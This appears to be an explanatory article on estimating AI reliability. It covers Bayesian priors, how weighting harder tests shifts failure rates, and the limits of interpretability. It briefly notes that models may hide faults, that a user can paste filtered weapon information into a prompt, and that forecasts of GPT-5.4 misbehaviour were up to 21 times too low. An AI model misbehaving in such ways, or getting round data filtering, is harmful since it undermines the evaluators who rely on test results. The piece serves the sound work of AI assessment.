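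More data soon made the choice of prior unimportant. In one simulation, the central estimates under different priors spanned 0.38 percentage points with 1,900 results and 0.06 with 19,000. The assumed mix of tasks mattered far more. Zhao's example of two reading tests is based on GPT-4o's uneven scores in this paper. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues raised the weight of the harder test from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's estimated reliability fell sharply. The estimate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, changed much less. By simple weighting, its failure rate rises only from 11% to 15%. The researchers had no record of real use, so they based their standard weights on the sizes of the test sets.

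The suggested priors are modest. In one example, an expert's belief about a model, based on past use or structured interviews, counts as much as 30 to 100 observations. That could matter for a claim of 90% reliability, but it would replace at most about 3% of the 3,000 failure-free tests needed to support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

Stronger priors would need stronger evidence about the model. Knowing how the developer trained it helps a little. If the developer removed documents about a certain weapon from the training data, the model will probably explain that weapon less well, but a user can paste the missing information into the prompt. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, might one day reveal failures that tests have not triggered, but its methods are still too unreliable to give much confidence that a model has no hidden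 faults. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to produce a particular symbol, but could not reliably predict from its internal activity when it would do so.

The record of earlier forecasts may be a better source for a prior. When Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. An assessor might conclude, with 95% confidence, that another misbehaviour's rate is at most 21 times its forecast. If the forecast is one in 100,000 and 1,000 tests are clean, the most pessimistic prior consistent with that conclusion gives an expected rate of about 23 failures per 100,000, compared with 100 if the assessor had treated all failure rates as equally plausible before testing. But this prior rests on 20 forecasts for a single release, which covered only kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew to look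 for.
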